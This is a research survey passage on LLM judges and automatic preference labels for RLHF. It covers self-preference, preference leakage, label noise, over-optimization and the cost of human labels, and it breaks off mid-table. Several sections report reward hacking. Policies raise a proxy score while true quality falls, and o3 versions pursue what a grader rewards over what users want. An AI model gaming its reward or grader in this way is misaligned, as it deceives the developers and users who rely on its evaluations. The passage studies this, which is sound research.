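Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that researchers have often mistaken a judge's uncertainty for self-preference. A judge that gets a question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, and so may vote for its own wrong answer by chance. To test this, they replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers 37.6% of the vote on average, only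 4.9 points more than it gave the replacements. Across nine datasets, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The remaining self-preference was larger for some stronger judges, including Qwen2.5 32B at 11.9 points.

A judge may favour responses from its own model family. This bias is a greater risk when the candidate responses come from a mixed pool of models, like the one behind UltraFeedback, because models related to the judge may win pairs they should lose. When all the candidates come from one policy, this bias can't decide the label, but the judge may still choose the response that sounds most like its own writing.

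### Models trained on the judge's answers

A judge can also favour a model trained on the judge's own answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this preference leakage. In *Preference Leakage*, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They then trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers and had the three original models judge the copies.

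Their leakage score compares how two judges rate the same copies. Suppose GPT-4o gives the copy trained on its answers a win rate of 60%, while Gemini gives that copy 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above average. The score is the average of this excess and the same excess for Gemini and its copy. With Mistral 7B as the small model, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so the effect depends on the models.

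Leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini became weaker as the judge and the source of the training data became less closely related.

| Source of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, using new prompts | 22.3% |
| Another model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series in the same family | 2.8% |

The judges couldn't reliably identify the copies trained on their answers, but a small text classifier told the three copies apart 82.4% of the time, so the copies had picked up recognisable habits. In a later test, rewriting the responses to remove their style lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%.

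Training on preference labels causes much less of this leakage than training on model answers. When GPT-4o and Gemini only labelled pairs for DPO, the leakage score was 5.2%. A developer should still evaluate the finished policy with a judge other than the labeller, particularly if the labeller also wrote the fine-tuning answers, as gpt-oss-120b did for LLM-jp-4.

Li and colleagues also tested remedies for GPT-4's bias towards models trained on its own answers, using pairs that people had labelled. They measured how much more often GPT-4's mistakes favoured those models than their opponents. The difference was 17.8 points without a remedy, 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning and 18.7 after paraphrasing the responses. Measuring the bias on a separate set of examples and subtracting it from the scores worked much better, reducing the difference to 7.3.

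### Different verdicts from identical runs

A judge can give different verdicts on the same input because it draws its words at random unless the developer sets the temperature to 0. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% at a temperature of 1.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the labels more repeatable but not more accurate. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 8B had the highest repeat reliability (0.992) but also the strongest bias towards one position, and it made many of the same mistakes every time.

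Taking a majority vote over several runs of a judge helps when its errors are random, but makes the label less accurate when a bias makes the judge favor the wrong response. If a judge picks the right response with a probability of 0.6 on each independent run, a majority of five is right 68% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, because the wrong response is longer or comes first, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

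### Problems the judge can't solve

A judge usually needs to solve a problem or check the steps to recognise a correct solution. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to label responses to several kinds of prompt, then compared samples of 500 pairs with human labels. The judge agreed with the human labels on 78% of open questions, 56% of mathematics problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions. It tended to favour detailed, attractively written responses even when their answers were wrong.

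The researchers then gave the judge the standard answers. The judge first checked each response's final answer and ranked correct responses above incorrect ones. It compared reasoning only when both responses were correct, and the researchers left pairs of wrong responses as ties. Accuracy rose to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple choice, while the labelling cost per prompt rose by only about 9%. This method works only for prompts with a known answer.

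Many judges no longer need that much help. The table shows how often some of the judges Norman and colleagues tested matched human preferences on MT-Bench and picked the objectively correct response on JudgeBench.

| Judge | MT-Bench, human preference | JudgeBench, correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
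| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% |

The researchers switched off built-in reasoning in several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, so these may do better in normal use. More capable judges have since appeared, but cheap ones still make many mistakes on hard problems. For example, gpt-oss-120b, the judge for LLM-jp-4, got about one in seven wrong.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on JudgeBench was almost 30 points higher than GPT-4o's, but its agreement with people on MT-Bench was less than 2 points higher. A more capable judge therefore makes fewer mistakes about facts and reasoning but is only slightly better at predicting which of two acceptable answers people will like.

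### Reward models that barely use the instruction

A reward model scores each response separately and gives the same score on every run, so it avoids order effects and random variation. However, training can leave it insensitive to the instruction. Both responses in a training pair answer the same instruction, so the model can reduce its loss by learning what good answers generally look like, without learning whether they fit the instruction.

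Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, tested reward models with pairs of similar instructions that need different answers. In one pair, the first instruction asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the second asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). Both answers look equally good on their own, so a reward model has to use the instruction to choose between them.

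Given an instruction, reward models built on LLaMA 7B picked the right answer 53.6% of the time. Given an answer, they picked the right instruction 49.4% of the time. People scored 82.8% and 81.7% on these two tasks. The models' scores rose only to 57.3% and 54.1% when the researchers replaced training examples with versions that used synonyms and averaged each score with those of similar training examples.

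These figures are for early models. The best reward models of 2025 did far better than chance at picking the response that followed a precise instruction, although this was still a weak area for them on RewardBench 2.

Surface features can also mislead reward models. On the first RewardBench, for example, formatting revealed which mathematics answers were correct. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the middle layers of reward models contained a better signal of human preference than the final score, so the final score may omit some useful information.

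### Disagreement that isn't error

People value different qualities in a response, and a single label doesn't show which one decided their choice. One answer may be more helpful than another but also more likely to cause harm. Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, cites earlier studies in which annotators agreed only 60% to 75% of the time, and attributes much of the disagreement to such trade-offs.

To test this, Quan divided 200 pairs of creative texts into two groups. Three annotators chose the better text directly in one group, and in the other they rated five qualities, including readability and richness of content, before choosing. They agreed more about the separate qualities than about which text was better overall, and rating the qualities first increased agreement on the final choice. Clearer questions can therefore reduce disagreement, but annotators still have to decide how much each quality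 should count.

Suppose 60% of users prefer a short answer and 40% a detailed one. A labeller that matches the majority will always choose the short answer. The Bradley–Terry model can represent the split with a reward difference of log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, but only if the data contain several people's choices. A single label per pair can't show whether the preference was nearly even or unanimous, and collecting more labels from the same judge doesn't show what other people want.

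Scoring each quality separately can preserve some of this information. Quan trained parts of a reward model on individual qualities and then trained the model to combine their scores, which raised accuracy on human role-play preferences from 56% to 68%. The final score still reflects one set of priorities, but a developer can see the separate scores and weight them differently.

### Panels and rubrics

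Using several judges reduces the influence of any one model's biases, but the results depend on which judges are chosen and how their votes are weighted. In Awuni and colleagues' tests, changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced across model families. In *CAREBench*, a panel with equal weights agreed less with people than one with calibrated weights. Strong judges also share many errors, so adding more of them can add little new information.

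Rubrics can improve a judge's accuracy, as Weng and colleagues' prompt-specific criteria did, but they don't reliably prevent self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the bias was no weaker without a rubric, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports that it persists with detailed criteria. On medical and coding tests, the bias was stronger for longer outputs, which may be harder to check.

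### Training judges to be consistent

In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to ignore irrelevant changes and to give responses individual scores that agree with its comparisons between them. They first fine-tuned a model on judgements with explicit rubrics, then used DPO to favour sound judgements over ones influenced by order, length or formatting. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward agreement between the scores and the comparisons.

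The 8-billion-parameter version matched human labels on 76.8% of one test set, up from 69.6% before training. Leaving out the DPO stage reduced this to 75.7%, and leaving out reinforcement learning reduced it to 74.5%. The judge's separate scores and direct comparisons agreed 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6%, so about a third still conflicted. The researchers measured this consistency on data from the same pipeline as the training set, so the gain may be smaller on other data.

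Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, supervise the judge's reasons as well as its verdict. A judge can pick the right response for a bad reason, and training on verdicts alone rewards it anyway. Their method, DeCert, asks whether the evidence is sound, whether the explanation covers the important differences, and whether it supports the verdict. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and they combine as

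quality of reasons = (soundness × coverage × support)^(1/3)

A very low value on any measure therefore pulls down the whole score. To rank several judgements of the same pair, the researchers use

total = (correct verdict + λ × quality of reasons) / (1 + λ)

where a correct verdict counts as 1, an incorrect one as 0, and λ is between 0 and 1. Even a perfect explanation can't lift a wrong verdict above a right one. When all the sampled verdicts are right, the method can still train the judge to prefer the best explanation over the worst.

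After being trained to give better reasons, Llama 3.1 8B judged 60.0% of human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3 correctly in both orders, up from 45.2%. For Qwen3 8B, the share rose from 53.6% to 62.9%. Neither model trained on swapped pairs, so learning to give better reasons seems to have made their verdicts less dependent on position. The share of explanations whose conclusion didn't follow fell from 21.5% to 3.3%, but 25.1% still made general claims of correctness without concrete evidence.

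The method helped less with difficult problems. On JudgeBench, Qwen3 8B trained this way was right in both orders on 52.0% of pairs, compared with 48.3% after training on verdicts alone. Sun and colleagues tested only 8-billion-parameter models. Also, a better explanation doesn't prove that the judge used the reasons it gave to decide.

### Reading the judge's internal activations

A judge's internal activations may contain a better answer than its verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram recorded the activations of 50 open-weight judges while each judge compared two responses. They then fitted a probe, a small classifier that predicts the human choice from those activations. Fitting the probe leaves the judge unchanged but requires some human labels.

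The table shows average agreement with human labels on six of the eight test sets. "Length alone" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only response lengths.

| Test set | Length alone | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
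| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| Anthropic's human preferences | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The largest gains came where length predicted the label, so the probe may have partly learned whether longer or shorter responses usually win. When the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe's accuracy on LLMBar fell from 84.6% to 68.6%. That is still well above the accuracy of the verdicts, and above the 50.7% that the probe reached with shuffled labels.

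On JudgeBench, the probe did no better than averaging both orders, apparently because most of the judges had little useful information to recover. On LLMBar, the judges did have useful information that their verdicts didn't reflect. This difference helps separate bias from lack of competence. The probe also gave no advantage on two tasks where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric.

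The recovered signal can improve training labels. On LLMBar, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters reached 78.7% accuracy on only 80 held-out pairs after DPO with the probe's labels, compared with 46.3% using the judge's verdicts and 82.5% using human labels. On RewardBench 2, where verdict labels already worked well, the probe added 1.1 to 2.5 points.

Developers can use a probe only if they have access to the judge's activations, which rules out most commercial models. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest first checking how well length alone predicts a small set of human labels. In their tests, a probe was worth fitting when length predicted about 75% or more of the labels correctly. Below that, averaging both orders usually worked about as well.

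## What do label errors do to the trained model?

Random label errors make preference data less informative, but a developer can make up for most of the loss by collecting more pairs. Systematic errors do more harm because the policy learns them along with the real preferences, and collecting more pairs reinforces them. Automatic labels contain both kinds of error. Even so, when researchers at Google compared automatic and human labels in 2023, people liked the policies trained on each about equally.

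### How random flips weaken a preference

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability p, and a random error then reverses the label with probability e. The recorded label favours A if people preferred A and no error occurred, or if they preferred B and an error did occur. The chance of this is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If the correct label favours response A with probability p = 0.9, and each label is flipped with probability e = 0.2, the labels favour A only 74% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between A and B equals the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The errors reduce it from 2.20 to 1.05, so a reward model fitted to these labels learns less than half of the true difference.

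Label errors don't change which response is preferred as long as the share of flipped labels, e, is below 0.5, but they shrink strong preferences more than weak ones. With 20% of labels flipped, a pair with p = 0.6 keeps about 60% of its log-odds, while a pair with p = 0.99 keeps 29%. An overwhelming preference therefore looks much like an ordinary one in the noisy labels.

For close pairs, flips multiply the distance between p and 0.5 by (1 − 2e) but hardly change the random variation of each label. The error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the number needed to rank a pair correctly grows roughly as 1 / (1 − 2e)².

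| Labels flipped | Labels needed, compared with none flipped |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

A developer can collect the extra labels from different pairs instead of labeling the same pair 25 times, because the model learns features that many pairs share, such as whether an answer is correct.

### Why more data doesn't remove a bias

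Suppose that, on some type of question, people prefer the longer answer 40% of the time and a judge picks it 60% of the time. A model trained on 100 of the judge's labels would estimate people's preference for the longer answer at 60%, give or take 5 percentage points. With 10,000 labels, the margin of error would shrink to half a point, but the estimate would still be 20 points too high.

Many real errors fall between pure noise and a fixed bias, because a labeller is more likely to be wrong on some pairs than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulates such errors with a small model that uses features such as length to predict the chance that each pair's label is flipped. The formula above still applies to each type of pair, with its own value of e. If a judge is wrong on 45% of the pairs in which the worse answer is longer, a model trained on a very large dataset could still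 learn the right order for those pairs, but at 55%, (1 − 2e) is negative and the model learns the reverse order.

The 50 open-weight judges tested on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the worse answer looks better, were wrong more than half the time. Even if a judge has a high overall agreement rate, its labels can train the model to do the reverse of what people want on a minority of pairs.

A systematic error does little harm if it doesn't favour any type of response. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a study of reward models trained on graded labels, reports that shifting the grades systematically barely changed the models' accuracy.

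### Training on deliberately flipped labels

Researchers can measure the effect of label errors by flipping some labels at random and training on the result. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) does this for two tasks. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, 10 percentage points more noise lowered the policy's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This fits the table above, where going from 30% to 45% multiplies the labels needed by 16. With 45% of labels wrong, policies still won more than half of their comparisons, but they won less than half when the labels were completely random.

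*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) gives four sets of DPO results, measured by win rate against the fine-tuned starting model. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered the win rate by 5.0 to 8.5 points, and flipping 40% lowered it by 15.6 to 19.4 points. Dr.DPO, a variant designed to tolerate bad labels, lost at most 2.8 points with 20% flipped and 3.9 to 12.4 points with 40% flipped. Public preference datasets already contain label errors, so the true error rates were higher than the percentages flipped.

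A developer who knows the flip rate can correct the loss for it. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) proposes a loss that removes the average effect of random flips:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss with the label as given − e × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over the flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the correct labels. But dividing by (1 − 2e), where e is the flip rate, magnifies the random variation, so the correction doesn't restore the information that the flips destroyed. It also assumes the same flip rate for every pair, so it can't remove a preference for long answers from the labels.

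Another approach is to give less weight to pairs that look mislabeled. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests this method and ordinary DPO against a policy trained by DPO on unflipped labels. With 10% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO won 45.9% of comparisons and the weighted version won 53.4%. With 30% flipped, they won 34.5% and 55.1%. But the weighted version caught only about 30% of the flipped labels and wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of the others. Removing flips alone can't beat training on unflipped labels, so some of the advantage must come from elsewhere, perhaps from giving less weight to pairs that were doubtful to begin with.

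### Policies trained on human and on automatic labels

The errors in all of these experiments were artificial. Lee and colleagues tested real ones in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, first released in 2023. They used reinforcement learning to train some policies on labels from the large version of Google's PaLM 2 and others on human labels. The policies and reward models all came from the smallest version of PaLM 2. The automatic labels disagreed with the human ones on 22% to 31% of pairs, depending on the task.

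People then ranked the policies' responses.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic labels against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| Automatic labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between automatic and human labels was statistically significant. On a third task, people rated 88% of responses from the policy trained on automatic labels as harmless, compared with 76% from the policy trained on human labels and 64% from the starting model.

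Some of both trained policies' gain over the starting model came from writing longer summaries. After an adjustment for length, their win rates on summaries fell to similar levels, 59% and 61%.

Better labels seemed to produce a better policy, although the evidence is thin. Lee and colleagues trained two summarisation policies on labels from the same judge with different prompts. The judge agreed with people on 76.1% of pairs with a short prompt, and on 78.0% with detailed instructions and a request to reason first. People preferred the policy trained on the detailed prompt's labels 59% of the time, or 55% after the adjustment for length. That is a large effect for a 1.9-point difference in agreement, but part of it may be chance because the researchers trained only one policy per prompt.

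In the same study, a much less accurate labeller made the trained policy only slightly worse. When the smallest PaLM 2 labelled the summaries instead of the large one, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to 62.7%, but the trained policy's win rate against the starting model fell only from 71% to 68%. This is possibly because many of the small model's errors were close to random. For 56% of pairs, it picked the same position even after the two responses were swapped, and position is unrelated to a response's content. Such errors would mostly cancel out over the dataset's 92,000 comparisons.

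The models in this test are several generations old. More recent experiments tend to compare automatic labellers with one another, so it is less certain that human and automatic labels would still tie.

### Over-optimization

A policy trained on a labeller's preferences learns to raise the labeller's score, which is only a proxy for quality. At first, quality usually rises too. With enough training, the policy may start producing responses that score well without being good, and quality then falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimization.

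Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs and fitted smaller reward models to those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by taking the best of n samples. With both methods, true quality rose and then fell.

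If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true score follows

best of n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how much the proxy's errors reduce that improvement as optimization continues. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best of 5 samples has a true score of 0.70, the best of 150 reaches the peak of 1.00, and the best of 60,000 scores only 0.66. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula to results for up to 1,000 samples and found that it also predicted the result for 60,000.

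Larger reward models and more labels gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than guessing. The KL penalty acted much like stopping training early and didn't improve the true score a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

Random noise in the scores can't easily explain why quality falls. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. The expected true gain is then

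gain in proxy score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is a real gain in quality, so more optimization still improves the policy, though by less than the score indicates. Quality can fall only if the noise has a different distribution, such as one with extreme values, or if the errors depend on what the response is like. Gao and colleagues think it falls mainly because the policy starts producing responses that don't fit the patterns the reward model learned. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding extra length well after it stops improving the answers.

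### What researchers have found since

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), DPO and similar methods also get worse as the policy moves far from its starting point.

The amount of preference data limits how far a policy can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that, in a simplified model, the true gain can't exceed roughly

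σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log M)

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and M is the number of labelled pairs. This leaves out a factor for how well labels on one prompt carry over to another. A developer should therefore let K grow in line with log M, since a smaller K wastes some of the data and a larger one risks over-optimization. Labels also have steeply diminishing returns. Going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 pairs raises the limit by only about 22%.

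To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true quality and fitted much smaller models to between 600 and 300,000 of its labels. The best achievable gain grew with the square root of log M, as predicted. The pattern held, though slightly less closely, when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels. This supports the view that more data can overcome random errors, but the experiment did not test bias, because the noise favoured no feature. The researchers also selected among existing responses instead of training a policy, and used no human labels.

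Optimising an inaccurate proxy doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks responses perfectly, so optimising it does no harm. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a proxy most needs to be accurate among the best responses, since those are the ones a policy learns to produce. A labeller may therefore do little damage by confusing bad answers with terrible ones, but it limits the policy if it can't tell good answers from excellent ones.

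In other cases, quality falls almost from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning against a flawed reward. Between training steps 15 and 45, the reward rose while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a limit on it would hardly have prevented the decline. By the end, the model had lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on a set of 320 questions, and its answers were 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

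The policies in Gao and colleagues' experiments weren't capable enough to manipulate their reward model deliberately, and the researchers warned that their formulas might fail for models that could. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 that their grader rewarded one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in reinforcement learning more often did what the grader rewarded.

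### Does a labeller's benchmark score predict the policy?

Developers often choose a labeller by its benchmark score because training a policy with every available one would be expensive. Lee and colleagues found an early sign that a higher-scoring labeller may not produce a better policy. The reward model used to train their better summarisation policy matched 74.2% of human choices on held-out pairs, compared with 77.9% for the one used to train the worse policy.

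Frick and colleagues studied this question using human votes. They sampled 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts and had nine reward models label them. Each reward model's highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the rejected one came from a randomly drawn rank, the same for all nine. They then trained nine policies with DPO and put them on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

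The best policy had an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model, which means people would prefer it about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original model. One of those four was trained on labels from the largest labeller in the test, which had 340 billion parameters.

Accuracy on individual human votes predicted these results best, with a correlation of 0.77. Giving more weight to each reward model's weakest categories raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. How well a reward model ranked whole language models barely predicted the results, and scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with them.

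With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, which makes the best one look better than it is. The votes used to measure accuracy and the votes on the finished policies both came from Chatbot Arena, so accuracy on these votes may predict less well for other users.

Malik and colleagues found that the effect of a reward model's errors depends on how the developer uses it. Across 113 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the response each model picked as the best of 16. Among 17 reward models used for PPO training, the link was much weaker. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought it to around 60. Some high-scoring reward models gave much worse results because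 their developers had built them from a different base model than the policy, or trained them on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise copying the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself. An automatic pipeline that picks the best of several samples and then trains with DPO partly resembles both tests, so neither result applies to it directly.

Two judges with nearly the same accuracy can produce very different policies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same Qwen3 8B policy by reinforcement learning with either Qwen3 14B or the specialised RRM-32B as the judge. The judges' scores on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points. The policy trained with Qwen3 14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

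Lai and colleagues trace the difference to correct verdicts given for bad reasons, such as preferring a sympathetic answer because it has bullet points. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with unsound reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3 14B. They also compared several judges by the average performance of the policies trained with them. Label accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with that performance, depending on the benchmark, while the share of verdicts that were correct for sound reasons had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. These correlations rest on only a handful of judges, several of which the researchers had trained themselves, and a single collapsed policy can change them a great deal.

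Training an 8-billion-parameter judge on verdicts alone showed the same problem. The judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the resulting policy's average score fell slightly, from 58.1 to 57.6. When training also rewarded sound reasons, the judge's accuracy was 89.8% and the policy's average was 59.7.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that RewardBench scores broadly tracked the quality of reward models, but that a higher score didn't ensure a better policy. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward mostly by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. For preferences that vary from user to user, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of only 0.03 to 0.37 between scores on three benchmarks and the results of PPO.

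### When similar judges label and evaluate

A developer can miss all of these problems by evaluating the policy with the judge that labelled its training data, or with a similar one. Training moves the policy toward answers the judge prefers, including those it prefers by mistake, and the evaluation then counts those mistakes as improvements.

Suppose training raises a policy's true quality by 0.2 on the Bradley–Terry scale. It also makes the answers longer, which adds another 0.5 to the labeller's score but doesn't make people like them more. People would prefer the new policy to the old one σ(0.2) = 55% of the time, but the win rate measured with the labeller would be σ(0.7) = 67%. With a judge that has half the labeller's length bias, it would be 61%. Evaluating with a different judge therefore helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the labeller's, and strong judges from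 different companies share many errors.

The inflation is usually harder to see than it was for the policy that kept winning with empty responses. When Lai and colleagues used Qwen3 8B as the judge for its own training, the policy gained an average of 12.2 points on three chat benchmarks that LLM judges score, but lost an average of 1.5 points on four tests of mathematics, science and coding with checkable answers. We can't tell from these scores whether the policy became better at chat or learned a style that language models like.

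Tests of a judge can also be circular. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write the reference reasons for their benchmark and also decide whether other judges' reasons matched them. Gemini 3 Pro then scored best, with unsound reasons for only 5.6% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. The researchers checked its decisions against human annotators', but a model is still likely to agree with reasons it wrote itself.

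Frick and colleagues avoided circular evaluation by using only human votes and checkable answers. Lee and colleagues used an LLM judge to help choose which version of each policy to keep, but left the final comparison to people. Human evaluation can also be circular if the labels came from people. If labellers liked longer answers and the policy learned to write them, evaluators may prefer its answers for their length too.

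## How should scarce human labels be combined with automatic ones?

A developer who can afford only a few human labels should use the first several hundred on a random sample of pairs to estimate how often the automatic labeller is wrong. The developer can then use further labels on pairs the automatic labeller probably got wrong, or to measure a bias and subtract it during training. Researchers report large savings from both methods, but most of their experiments simulated the human labels, so the savings with real annotators are uncertain.

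The main reason to buy human labels is to detect bias in the automatic ones, since collecting more automatic labels can make up for random errors but can't reveal a bias.

### Checking a random sample

To estimate an agreement rate a to within m either way, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / m²

human-labelled pairs. If the rate is around 75% and the margin is 3 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.1875 / 0.0009, or about 800. Halving the margin to 1.5 points takes 3,200 pairs. The size of the training set hardly matters, so 800 pairs are enough whether it contains 50,000 pairs or 5 million.

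Each subgroup of interest needs its own sample. If 800 pairs cover eight subjects equally, each subject has 100 pairs and a margin of 8.5 points. A 5-point margin for every subject would take about 2,300 labels, and a 3-point margin 6,400. A random sample contains few pairs from small subgroups. Fewer than 1% of LLM-jp-4's pairs come from safety instructions, so a random sample of 800 would contain fewer than eight of them. A developer who wants to check safety labels has to draw extra pairs from that group, then give them less weight when calculating the overall rate.

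### Close comparisons

Finding out which of two models people prefer can take many more labels. If people choose the better model with probability ½ + δ, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the number of judgements needed as

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

A developer needs about 731 judgements to have a 90% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that a model wins 56% of comparisons rather than half. For a model that wins 53%, the developer needs about 2,900. These figures leave out ties, so the developer has to collect more judgements than this.

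Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes each on Chatbot Arena, six were close, with a win rate within 10 points of even. Their typical margin was 7.2 points, which takes about 500 votes to detect.

The same formula helps a developer choose between two judges. Suppose one matches people on 75% of pairs and the other on 73%, and they disagree with each other on 26%. Only the disagreements show which judge is better. On 14% of all pairs only the first judge matches people, and on 12% only the second does, so the first matches people on 53.8% of the disagreements. Detecting that advantage takes about 1,800 human labels. The developer can find enough disagreements by running both judges on about 6,800 pairs, and people need to label only the pairs where the judges disagree.

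Choosing prompts carefully may not reduce the number of human judgements needed. Lee proves that no way of distributing the judgements across prompts helps much when the difference between two models is spread evenly over many types of prompt. If a few types account for most of the difference, a short screening round can find them.

Lee suggests first estimating the margin between the models from 30 to 100 judgements. This helps spot hopeless cases, but the prediction is rough. A 56% win rate from 50 judgements has a margin of error of 14 points, so the models could be equal or far apart.

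The formula also assumes that the judgements are independent. If every pair of them has a correlation of 0.001, for instance because annotators share the same ambiguous guidelines, even an unlimited number would give no more precision than 1,000 independent ones, which is fewer than the 1,051 needed to detect a 55% win rate. Lee found almost no such correlation on Chatbot Arena, but a small team of annotators may be more alike than the site's visitors.

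### Finding labels that are probably wrong

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to decide which automatic labels people should check. The method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, using a description of the task and of what makes a good response.
2. The developer fits a reward model to these labels and calculates r(chosen) − r(rejected) for every pair.
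3. A program sorts the pairs by this difference. A large positive difference means that the label fits the pattern the reward model learned from the whole dataset. A negative difference means that the label goes against the pattern and may be wrong.
4. The program reverses the labels with the most negative differences. People label the pairs just above them in the list.
5. The developer fits a new reward model to the human-labelled pairs, each repeated four times, and to pairs high in the list. The process then returns to step 3.

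The researchers ran this on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label all of it. In total, people labeled about 9,700 of Anthropic's 161,000 preference pairs (6%) and about 6,500 of 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries (7%).

On separate test pairs, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on Anthropic's data and from 78.8% to 88.0% on the summaries. Training another reward model on the fully relabelled datasets raised accuracy further, to 91.8% and 89.6% respectively. When people labelled 6% of the data, each human label added about 16 times as much accuracy as a randomly placed one on Anthropic's data, and about 5 times as much on the summaries.

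The researchers also trained policies with DPO on each kind of label. The table gives each policy's win rate against the fine-tuned starting model, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Labels | Anthropic's data | Summaries |
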